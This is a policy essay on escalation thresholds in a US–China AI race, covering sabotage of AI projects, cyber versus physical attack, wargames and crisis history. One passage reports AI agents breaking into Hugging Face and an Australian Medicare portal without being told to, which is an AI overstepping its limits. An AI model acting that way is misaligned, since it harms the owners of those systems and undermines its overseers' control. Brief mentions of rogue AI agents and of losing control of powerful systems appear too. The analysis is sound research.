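| Physical attack | Striking a datacentre or the power plant that supplies it | Force across a border, deaths, direct fire between great powers |
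| Wider hostilities | Attacking many datacentres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | All of these, and eventually nuclear use |

States spy on each other constantly, and when they catch a spy they may expel a few diplomats and then carry on. But a hacker who breaks into an AI developer's network to read its code may also be able to change it. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces. An AI developer that found an intruder in its network would also have difficulty telling espionage from an attack.

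The theft of model weights is hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues group it with covert sabotage, although the victim's project keeps running. A commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently one of the co-authors, explains that theft, like sabotage, narrows the gap between the two countries. The thief's government would probably call the theft ordinary spying, but the victim might disagree because it had lost its most valuable product.

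Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is a well-known precedent for covert sabotage. This sort of attack is easy to hide in AI training, because results are hard to predict and engineers may blame a disappointing run on a bug. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of these attacks to disrupt a project severely "with minimal diplomatic fallout". That may be true of a single attack, but a boundary won't restrain a state that expects to cross it unnoticed. Secret sabotage also creates false alarms, because a government that expects it can mistake an ordinary failed training run for an enemy attack.

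An overt cyberattack openly damages a rival's project without necessarily killing anyone or sending soldiers across a border, so the older lines don't clearly apply. An attack on a power plant is more dangerous because it could also cut off power to homes and hospitals. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could risk nuclear war even if it used only cyberattacks against an American project, because the United States has left open a nuclear response to a destructive enough cyberattack.

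A physical attack would cross several older lines at once. A Chinese missile fired at a datacentre in Texas would cross a border, probably kill people, and break the old rule against direct fire. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on datacentres as "beyond the pale". For MAIM to work through physical attacks, governments would have to start seeing a large training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they want states to develop more kinds of cyberattack to avoid resorting to physical ones.

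Even this line has loopholes. An insider could start a fire, or agents could launch a small drone from a lorry parked nearby. Either would do physical damage, but a government could deny responsibility, much as it could for soldiers without insignia in the Berlin games. Building datacentres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would save lives in an attack. It might also weaken the line a little, since an attacker who expects to kill nobody has less reason to hold back.

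Datacentres are not off limits in wartime. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. These were commercial sites, and Iran was already attacking many other targets in the region, so the strikes did not start a new stage of the war. They are therefore poor evidence about an AI crisis, in which a strike on a datacentre might be the first act of war.

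### Surveys on cyber and physical attack

The boundary between cyberattack and physical attack is therefore the most promising one on the ladder. It can work as a firebreak only if people react to the method of an attack as well as to the damage. If they care only about damage, a cyberattack that does as much harm as a bomb will provoke the same response.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this with a survey experiment on almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. They summarised it in Good Authority and published the full study in 2019. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The versions varied in whether the attacker used computers, aircraft or nuclear weapons, and in how severe the consequences were.

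When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents would retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack. The figure was 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear one. The number of deaths was comparable, so the method made a difference of 13 percentage points between cyber and conventional attack. (The smaller difference between conventional and nuclear attack doesn't mean that the nuclear threshold is weaker, because the question was about airstrikes and not about nuclear retaliation.)

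The 13-point gap is real but not enormous. Two in five respondents would still have bombed the country responsible, so a president who wanted to bomb it would have had plenty of support.

Kreps and Schneider offered two kinds of explanation. People may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, because none had yet killed anyone directly. Or cyberattacks may really be different, since it is harder to tell who launched them, deaths from a failed water supply come days later, and there are no explosions to frighten people. If the first explanation is right, the gap could close after one lethal attack. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, thought states were getting closer to causing death and major destruction with cyberattacks. Their examples included Russia's attack on Ukraine's power grid in winter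 and a North Korean attack that disrupted British hospitals.

*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a second experiment, this one from the attacker's side. In it, 1,046 Americans judged possible American strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, whose weapon, chance of success and death toll varied at random. Deaths mattered most to respondents, but when deaths and effectiveness were equal, they preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes and liked nuclear weapons least.

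Together, the two results suggest that Americans seem readier to launch a cyberattack than an airstrike, and less ready to go to war over a cyberattack than over an airstrike. But a line between rivals holds only if people in both countries recognize it, and neither experiment surveyed anyone in China. The respondents were also members of the public, whereas leaders would make the decision, though with public opinion in mind.

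Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to uncertainty*, dispute the explanation. They argue from their own survey experiment that the covertness of an attack matters more than its method or effects, because people's reactions depend on how certain they are about who did it and when they find out. If so, cyberattacks provoke less anger mainly because they are usually secret. A state that openly wrecked a rival's datacentre with a cyberattack would lose much of that protection, and the third step of MAIM's ladder is an attack of this kind.

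Secrecy may not prevent retaliation either. In separate work on deniable attacks, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniability makes retaliation more likely but milder. A government that relied on deniability might avoid a war but still end up in a long exchange of sabotage.

Casualties increase the pressure to retaliate, whatever the method of attack. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,028 people in several countries. Like other research, it found support for retaliation when cyberattacks killed people. Sabotage of a datacentre need not kill anyone, which should help to keep the response limited.

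Sabotaging a rival's AI project could do extremely expensive damage, however. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes a study in which the political scientists Leal and Musgrave asked Americans how the country should respond to various cyberattacks. Respondents favored the harshest retaliation for attacks that killed people, but they thought billions of dollars of economic damage deserved about the same response as several deaths. The 33,000 H100 chips needed for a very large training run would cost around $1 billion at 2025 prices. Destroying them might hurt nobody, yet people might still want to retaliate almost as harshly as they would for a deadly attack.

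### A cyber and nuclear wargame with 580 players

Governments decide in groups after some argument. The wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to this than surveys, which ask individuals for a quick reaction. Its 580 players, in 115 teams, were mostly American, and more than half were senior professionals. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country facing a neighbour of equal strength.

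In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region, declared the region its own and hinted at using nuclear weapons. In the second it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions and explaining what they hoped to achieve.

The researchers varied only what the teams knew about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders order a launch. Some teams had an "exploit", a way into the neighbour's system that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had a way into theirs. Others had both or neither.

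| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and no team with only a cyber vulnerability used them in the second. Many players with only a vulnerability said it had made them more careful, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, since a government that fears losing control of its missiles has a reason to fire them while it still can.

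The exploit was more dangerous because it made teams confident. The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in equally uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

Players most often said they had used the exploit to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also called it a less escalatory option, thinking of it as covert and less visible than an air raid. But an attack on a nuclear command system is one of the most alarming kinds of cyberattack, since the victim may take it as preparation for a nuclear strike. One team gave its junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the team's command system, and it intended to tell the neighbour so.

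The exploit also led to physical attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a campaign to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack, nineteen combined it with other means such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned the campaign without it. The players therefore didn't treat the boundary between cyber and physical attack as a limit, and many used the cyberattack to make a physical attack look feasible. However, the neighbour had already invaded, so the players were not the first to use force.

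The teams had no live opponent and did not learn the results of their moves, so the game shows which actions people found acceptable at the start of an exchange, but not where the exchange would have ended. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme cyber weapon would change behaviour.

Their most reassuring result may not apply to AI. The vulnerable teams could wait, because their position would not necessarily be worse the next day. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence within months may think that waiting is too dangerous.

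### Cheap sabotage

If both sides see a gap between cyber and physical attack, that gap could limit an AI crisis, because each government could damage the other's project with cyberattacks and still expect to avoid a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to hope for this when they recommend more cyber weapons as a way to avoid physical strikes.

The same gap would make sabotage easier to choose. Nuclear strategists call a similar problem the stability-instability paradox, in which two states that feel sure neither will start a nuclear war become more willing to fight smaller ones. A government that believed a cyberattack would never lead to bombing would have less reason to hesitate before launching one, or before launching more. The wargame offers some support for this worry, since many players cited the lower risk of escalation as one of their reasons for using the exploit.

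A threat of sabotage is easier to believe if the attacker would lose little by carrying it out, which would help MAIM work. But the target would also lose little by retaliating. Each side might then damage the other's laboratories for months without agreeing on how much damage was too much.

The cap would also be hardest to keep when cyberattacks failed. Wildeford and Delaney note that a cyberattack alone may not stop an AI project, and that a developer could move its training elsewhere. The attacker would then have to accept its rival's success or try something more violent. A firebreak holds when both sides would rather stop than cross it, but a state that believed it was about to become permanently helpless might rather cross.

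We can't tell from past experience how serious this is. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no one has used cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It advises policymakers not to expect them to do much to calm such a crisis. The peaceful record of cyber operations comes mostly from quieter times, when neither government thought its survival was at stake.

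### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Every line on conduct assumes that the victim can infer something about the other government's intentions from an act. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, make this assumption less safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. American companies' agents also entered foreign and government systems without orders that year, including an Australian Medicare portal.

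Australia is an ally of the United States and was not in a crisis with it, so it had good reason to see such an intrusion as a company's failure rather than an American attack. China would have much less reason to accept that interpretation if an American agent turned up in the network of its leading AI laboratory during a confrontation over superintelligence. From inside the victim's network, an agent that had entered without being instructed to might look just like one that an intelligence service had sent.

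The Cold War rule against direct fire made an exception for a sentry who fired by mistake. Governments could try to agree on a similar exception for AI agents, under which an intrusion that nobody ordered would count as an accident if the company reported it quickly and helped repair the damage.

The exception would be easier to abuse than the old one. A sentry's officers know what they told him to do, but an AI agent may have chosen its own targets after receiving only a broad instruction, such as to find weaknesses in a type of software. A government could give agents a vague goal, expect them to break into a rival's systems, and truthfully say that it had never ordered them to. To show that an intrusion was accidental, a government would have to hand over the agent's instructions and records, which might reveal a lot about its most advanced AI.

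Intrusions that no one ordered most weaken the lower boundaries on MAIM's ladder, where the acts already look alike. They weaken the boundary below physical attack less, at least while agents can't fire missiles. But an agent that accidentally disabled a power plant could do as much damage as a deliberate attack, and the victim might have to decide how to respond before anyone knew what had happened.

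### Human control of nuclear weapons

The one line on conduct that the United States and China have stated together is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and both governments included it in their separate accounts of the meeting.

It has several of the qualities that make a line salient. Anyone can understand it without a definition of AI or a count of operations. Because it allows no machine to make the decision, the two sides don't have to agree on an acceptable number. They also have the same reason to fear crossing it, because a faulty machine could start a war that neither government wanted.

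The line was also easy to accept. Neither country had to dismantle anything or fall behind in a race, and no leader is eager to let a computer make his most important decision. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022.

Keeping to the Lima statement might be harder in a crisis. In the wargame, some teams that feared for their command systems planned to automate the launch of their nuclear weapons, so that a cyberattack couldn't prevent retaliation. The same pressure would tempt a real government to abandon human control. The team that passed authority down to junior commanders would have stayed within the statement's wording, since the commanders were human, but it too made an accidental launch more likely.

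The statement doesn't specify how much control is enough. A president with five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, and so is one with an hour and several advisers. Neither country can easily check what the other has built into its command system. A rule of "no AI research without a person in charge" would face the same difficulty, though far more people do AI research than make nuclear decisions.

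The statement also does not restrict attacks on AI projects. A government that relied on MAIM could not promise to leave its rival's projects alone, because MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage. It could promise not to attack them physically, or to keep its cyberattacks away from nuclear command systems. The second promise would complement the Lima statement, since it would remove one reason to automate a launch.

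The wargame suggests that governments would find it much harder to stay out of a rival's networks than to keep a person in charge of their own weapons. More than four-fifths of the teams with an exploit used it once the crisis became serious, and Schneider and colleagues warn that states have no real way to verify an adversary's restraint. A country can keep a person in charge of its weapons whatever its rival does, but if it stayed out of the rival's networks, it would give up an advantage without knowing whether the rival was doing the same.

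## Whether escalation drifts more easily without a line

A government could cross most of the candidate lines in an AI crisis gradually. It could take a training run 5% over a limit, leave its researchers slightly less to do each month, or spoil a few more of its rival's chips. Theory and laboratory experiments mostly support the idea that a crisis without a clear stopping place will keep growing in this way. But there is a serious argument for leaving lines vague, and the AI crisis games played so far don't show steady escalation.

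### Ten small steps

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling joked that a child must have invented salami tactics. In his example, parents tell a boy to stay out of the water, and he sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. While his parents decide whether that counts, he starts wading, and soon they are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

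Some invented numbers show how the parents lose. Suppose a rival can advance in ten steps. The defender loses 1 point with each step, and would lose 3 by responding in a way that stops the advance. Judging each step on its own, the defender accepts the loss of 1 to avoid the loss of 3. After ten steps it has lost 10, more than three times the loss it was avoiding.

Now suppose that step 5 means crossing a river, and both sides expect a defender who gives up the river to give up everything beyond it. Yielding step 5 then means losing steps 5 to 10, a total loss of 6. Responding means a loss of only 3, so the defender will respond. The rival can work this out and stops after step 4. Both sides now expect more losses to follow step 5, although the step itself does no more damage than before.

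The line also has to come early enough.

| Where the line lies | What yielding there would cost the defender | Is a response worth 3? | Steps the rival takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line | 1 at each step | No | 10 |
| Step 2 | 9 | Yes | 1 |
| Step 5 | 6 | Yes | 4 |
| Step 7 | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| Step 8 | 3 | It makes no difference | 7 or 10 |
| Step 9 | 2 | No | 10 |

A river at step 9 may be as wide as one at step 5, but the defender has only 2 left to protect there, so it gives up the river.

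This result depends on every step causing the same loss. In an AI crisis the last steps might matter far more than the first, because a government might tolerate a rival having better chatbots but not superintelligence. If the tenth step caused a loss of 20, even a line at step 9 would be worth defending, provided there was still time to respond.

The example also assumes that a response ends the whole advance. David Abecassis, in MIRI's critique of MAIM, doubts that sabotage would do this. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a response costing 3 only delays the next step, the defender may have to respond repeatedly, and a line becomes much harder to defend. Both sides must also know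 the costs. A rival who wrongly thought a response would cost 7 would cross the line at step 5 and be surprised by the response.

Less obviously, the defender in the example looks ahead only when there is a line. If both sides knew that there were exactly ten steps, they could reason backwards from the end. At step 9 or 10, the defender would lose more by responding than by yielding, and at step 8 the losses would be equal. Suppose the defender yields when the losses are equal. At step 7, four steps remain, so the defender would respond, and the rival could get no further than step 6. But then yielding step 3 would mean losing steps 3 to 6, also four steps, so the defender would respond there and the rival would stop after step 2. (If the defender responded when the losses were equal, the rival would stop after step 1.) Both sides would have found a stopping place by arithmetic, without needing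 a river to mark it. In a real crisis nobody knows how many steps are left, so the two sides need something else to fix their expectations.

The expectation about the river also needs a reason. A defender who has lost the river could still fight over step 6, where 5 remains at stake. People will expect it to give up only if nothing beyond the river stands out as clearly. The EPSILON 72 players saw nuclear weapons this way, since they knew of no reliable stopping place after the first one. If there were a river at every step, people could infer little from the loss of one about whether the defender would fight for the next.

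Nobody has to plan the ten steps. In escalation drift, each government may think it is only answering the other's last move. An AI crisis could contain both patterns, with one government moving gradually towards a system its rival fears while the rival moves gradually from spying to sabotage.

### Experiments with a hidden danger point

The best experimental evidence on unclear thresholds comes from research on climate change. Scientists think warming past a tipping point could cause sudden and severe damage, but they don't know exactly where the tipping points are. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied how groups behave under this kind of uncertainty.

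*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes how experiments of this type work. Each player has some money and decides how much to invest in imaginary cuts to emissions. If the group invests too little, it crosses the threshold and everyone suffers a large loss. Groups that know where the threshold lies can usually coordinate well enough to avoid crossing it, but when the location is uncertain, coordination collapses and groups almost always cross it.

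Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) explain in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that earlier research had found groups did just as well when they were unsure how bad the loss would be as when they knew, but failed when they were unsure where the danger began.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten people must put €50 into a pot between them, or each will lose €15. If the other nine have paid €5 each, the tenth can save himself €15 by paying €5, so he pays even if he cares about nobody else. His incentive is the same if the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, because the average is still €15.

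Suppose instead that nobody knows how much the pot needs, and that any amount up to €100 is equally likely. One more euro reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth only 15 cents to the person who pays it, so he keeps his euro. Everyone else does the same, and the pot stays empty, although each euro would have been worth €1.50 to the group.

If the amount lies somewhere between €45 and €55, an extra euro reduces the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the payer, so he pays again. With these numbers, an extra euro stops being worth more than it costs when the range is €15 wide, so groups should succeed with a range of €14 and fail with a range of €16.

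Barrett and Dannenberg tested a prediction of this kind in the laboratory, that collective action should succeed when uncertainty about the danger point is below a certain level and fail when it is above. Their results strongly supported the prediction, and behaviour was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near that level. So a danger point doesn't have to be exact, but restraint may fail suddenly once the point becomes too vague.

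A crisis between two states resembles these games in that each government gets the benefit of its own next step, while both share the risk of war. A government that can't tell which step is dangerous has an incentive to take one more.

The climate games differ greatly from a crisis, however. The experimenter sets a fixed threshold. In a crisis, the other government partly decides where the danger point is, and it can change its mind, conceal its intentions or bluff. Players in the games also gain nothing from one another's losses, whereas rivals often do. Having only two sides should make restraint easier, though, because each member of a pair gets half the benefit of his own contribution, rather than the tenth he would get in a group of ten.

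I think the experiments are a better guide to another danger in an AI crisis, that of someone losing control of a very powerful system. No government decides where that danger begins, both sides would suffer from it, and nobody knows what level of capability would cause it. Two governments might sincerely agree that the danger was real and still continue, because neither could tell which step was the last safe one.

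*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none. A government that warns of a vague limit may therefore get a little restraint from its rival, though perhaps not enough.

### The case for leaving a line vague

Schelling himself gave the strongest argument for vagueness. A government can't convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a small provocation, because the war would destroy it too. *The Strategy of Conflict* describes a more believable threat that "leaves something to chance". The government raises the risk that accident, panic or misjudgment will start a war, and it can't fully control what happens next. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person could slip without deciding to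 jump. A person can walk right up to the edge of a cliff if he can see it, but on the slope he has to stay well back because he doesn't know where he would lose his footing.

The example of the ten steps shows how much vagueness could achieve. With a clear line at step 5, the rival takes four steps in safety. Suppose instead that there is no line, but every step carries a 10% chance of a war in which the rival would lose 20. Each step gains him 1 but carries an expected loss of 2, so he takes none, not even the four that the clear line allowed.

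A clear line can also seem to permit whatever falls short of it. In a January 1950 speech, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded five months later, and people have argued ever since about whether the speech encouraged it. More recently, Connable, Campbell and Madden argue in *Stretching and Exploiting Thresholds for High-Order War* that Russia, China and Iran have eroded American influence by measures short of war, exploiting the threshold above which the United States would fight. The gap between cyber and physical attack could invite sabotage in the same way.

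Vagueness deters a rival only while he believes escalation is risky, and each step that passes without war gives him reason to doubt it. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that every step carries a 20% chance of war or that none carries any, so he puts the risk of the first step at 10%. After four steps without war, he should put the risk of the next one at about 6%.

*Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes a contest between Russia's strategy of manipulating uncertainty and an American strategy of reducing it through "learning by doing". The United States wanted to help Ukraine defend itself without going to war with Russia. It sent rocket artillery in 2022 and later promised air-defence missiles and tanks, watching Moscow's reactions along the way. The article judged that this had managed escalation successfully so far, though it named four challenges that could jeopardise further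 success. Russia's vague threats may well have slowed the deliveries, but they didn't stop a cautious United States from increasing its aid in stages. That was fortunate for Ukraine, although it also meant that the United States was looking for a danger point by moving towards it.

Vague threats are even riskier when waiting is also dangerous. In the example, a rival who expects to lose 3 by waiting will accept the 10% risk and take the step. Abecassis makes this point about AI, where deep uncertainty might make governments cautious but might also lead them to assume the worst about each other and act first.

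In the climate experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. This suggests that a government might do best to be clear about which act it will not tolerate but vague about how it will respond, which would keep some of the benefits of vagueness. American policy on Taiwan, known as strategic ambiguity, roughly does this. Abecassis notes that its implicit red line is the start of a large-scale Chinese attack. China would almost certainly know if it had crossed that line, but it can't be sure whether the United States would fight.

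MAIM comes close to doing the reverse. It describes the possible responses more clearly than the AI projects that would trigger them, and vagueness about the triggers seems to do the most harm.

### Three crises between nuclear powers

RAND's *Managing Escalation* examines whether leaders in real crises could identify an adversary's thresholds and use that knowledge to control escalation. American planners have a practical interest in this because one way to fight a limited war against a nuclear power is to put pressure on things it values enough to change its behaviour, but not so much that it retaliates unacceptably. RAND calls this the Goldilocks Challenge. Meeting it requires that such targets exist and that leaders can keep track of which ones they are.

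The study covers the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles into the sea near the island and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. According to the findings reprinted in OODA Loop's *What Does the Nuclear Age Teach Us About Managing Escalation?*, a government has little control over how its adversary interprets its actions. The adversary may see a message in an action that was uncoordinated, unauthorised or unrelated to the crisis. On 27 October 1962, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed over Soviet territory by mistake that day. Each government could have taken the other's action as deliberate escalation.

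Leaders were sometimes slow to realise that they were in a crisis, which delayed their signals and distorted their judgement of the other side's resolve. The value they placed on a target also changed during the crisis as they better understood the losses involved. An adviser who had correctly identified an adversary's threshold on Monday might be wrong by Friday. This seems to me a good argument for visible lines, such as rivers, which stay in place while people on either side change their minds.

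Some findings count against vague threats. A leader who feels he is losing control of a confrontation may not give in, and may even escalate to find out what is going on. Nuclear threats increased fear without changing behaviour much. In all three crises, the side with the weaker nuclear forces provoked the stronger one.

The 1969 crisis also complicates the case for lines. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soldiers of two nuclear powers then fought openly, which players in the Cold War games had tried to avoid. By October, Chinese leaders were leaving Beijing because they feared a surprise attack. RAND's *How to Manage Escalation with Nuclear Adversaries Like China* (2024) says that missteps and miscommunication had brought the two countries to the precipice of nuclear war. They avoided that war even though they had already crossed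 one of the clearest lines available, the one against open combat between their forces.

The three crises are good evidence that leaders often misjudge each other's thresholds. But all three ended without a major war, so they aren't good evidence that these mistakes usually lead to runaway escalation. RAND also says the three cases aren't a comprehensive sample. No major war between nuclear powers has ever happened, so there is no historical evidence of how much worse such mistakes would be during one.

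### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

The largest body of evidence on AI crises comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race between states and companies to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

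Most games had between eight and twelve players. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The groups came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in the dangers of AI. At least 39 games included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance. Players tended to be young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so Westerners usually imagined what China would do, much as Americans had played the Soviet Union in Cold War games.

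Each turn represented two years. Every team chose two policy actions, which it could keep secret, and decided where to direct its research. A facilitator then decided the results by judgement and sometimes dice. Players advanced through four levels of technology towards "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Players spied on each other from the start. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games, and teams also sabotaged each other's research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that many players seemed to think cyberattacks violated fewer norms than military force did. This agrees with the surveys in which Americans reacted less strongly to cyberattacks than to airstrikes.

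Military force usually played little part before the final stage. The main exception was Taiwan, which China invaded in about a third of the most recent games, largely to get control of its chip factories. The invasion crossed a defended border, one of the oldest bright lines, and slowed Western companies considerably, but it generally didn't end or decide the game.

The final stage was much more violent. In quite a few games, the side in second place launched cyber or military attacks to stop the leader from reaching transformative AI first. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

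Hostile acts became routine early on and stayed mostly below open war for several turns, until one side was about to win and the other escalated sharply. This doesn't look much like drift. The Blue teams in RAND's European games of the 1960s also went from small steps to a sudden large one, but they did so because matching moves had failed.

The rules may explain part of the jump. The game had victory conditions and a last turn, so players who were losing had no reason to hold back for later turns. League and Dawson's language models had likewise used nuclear weapons only when one side had orders to settle the dispute. But a real government might also think that no later move would count once its rival had superintelligence, which would make the jump one of the more realistic parts of the game.

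The games also offer evidence on whether a capability milestone can serve as a line. Players had a clearer milestone than any real government would, because the designers had defined the top level of technology and everyone knew it was coming. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy a system at that level whether it wanted to wait because of the danger. No team delayed for that reason. The leading team treated the milestone as a goal to reach, and the runner-up treated it as a reason to attack.

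Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the runner-up felt justified because it had no assurance that it would survive as an independent state afterwards. They came to believe that a good outcome often depends on the parties agreeing to respect each other's autonomy. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not.

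### Sabotage as a steady state

Abecassis reports a calmer pattern in two exercises, one he calls "Superintelligence Rising" (apparently Intelligence Rising) and a tabletop game based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a rapid race to superintelligence. In both, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. The sabotage stabilized rather than escalating into war, and both sides continued to make progress, but more slowly.

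This is evidence against runaway drift. The two sides had no agreed limit on sabotage, and each had reason to do more of it, but the exchange levelled off. Secrecy and modest damage may have let each government absorb an attack without having to answer it publicly. Or sabotage may not have worked well enough to frighten anyone. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether.

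A steady state that depends on sabotage failing could end if sabotage began to succeed, or if one side neared its goal despite the sabotage. The endgame attacks in Intelligence Rising suggest that the second is a real danger. I think the lack of a line makes small hostile acts normal but doesn't necessarily make them grow. The trouble comes later, when one side decides that small acts are no longer enough and has no recognised stopping point short of a large one.

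I wouldn't put much weight on this reading. Abecassis calls his own evidence a limited sample and doesn't say how many games it includes. The Intelligence Rising study relies on the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the study. They filled in reports after only 17 of the 43 games. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent, and phrases such as "quite a few games" are too vague to show how often players attacked.

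### RAND's exercises on AGI

RAND has run many more exercises, but they are less useful for this question because they have a different purpose. In its "Day After AGI" series, participants act as senior advisers to the US president and recommend what to do about a crisis. By late 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, for a total of over 1,400 player hours. Each session lasted two hours, so the average was roughly thirteen players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds.

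*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the scenario closest to an AI crisis between states, which RAND ran six times. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

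Participants did not agree on a point at which the United States should act against the Chinese programme. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Others worried more about the dangers of the technology, and were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. How far people would go depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. It also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI.

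RAND's participants had much the same difficulty with the term "AGI" as the players in Schelling's three-stage game had with their stages. They had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was plausible and whether the American company's claim was true before they could decide what either justified.

Other scenarios in the series focus on threats other than a rival state's AI project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in all, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

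Two Moonshots has no Chinese team to answer the Americans' moves. The exercise can show what American advisers might recommend at the start of a crisis, but not how two sides would escalate or whether they would settle on a shared stopping place. None of the AI exercises compared groups that had a clear line with otherwise identical groups that didn't, as the climate experiments did with their thresholds. A future study could run the same scenario with live teams on both sides and tell only half the groups about a rule such as "no physical attacks on datacentres". It would take dozens of games, and the players would have to include people from China.

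## How a line comes to be accepted

None of the AI exercises began with a line that both sides already accepted, whereas the Cold War games had one between nuclear and other weapons. Nuclear weapons are very unlike other weapons, but that alone didn't guarantee that people would accept the line. For much of the 1950s, the American government tried to persuade people that the difference didn't matter.

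### The Eisenhower administration's ordinary bomb

*Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) shows that many influential people in Washington in the early Cold War wanted to strike the Soviet Union first. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held that offence would be the only general means of defence in atomic warfare. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought the United States should attack at once. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower seriously considered the idea, but neither would approve an unprovoked attack.

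A government can refuse to start a nuclear war and still want to use nuclear weapons in a conventional one. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said the country must somehow remove the "taboo" on using them. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. In March 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet.

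Schelling reviewed these documents in his Nobel lecture of December 2005. He thought Eisenhower's remark about bullets was more an exhortation than a policy decision. That seems right, since no one would need to keep calling nuclear weapons ordinary if people already saw them that way.

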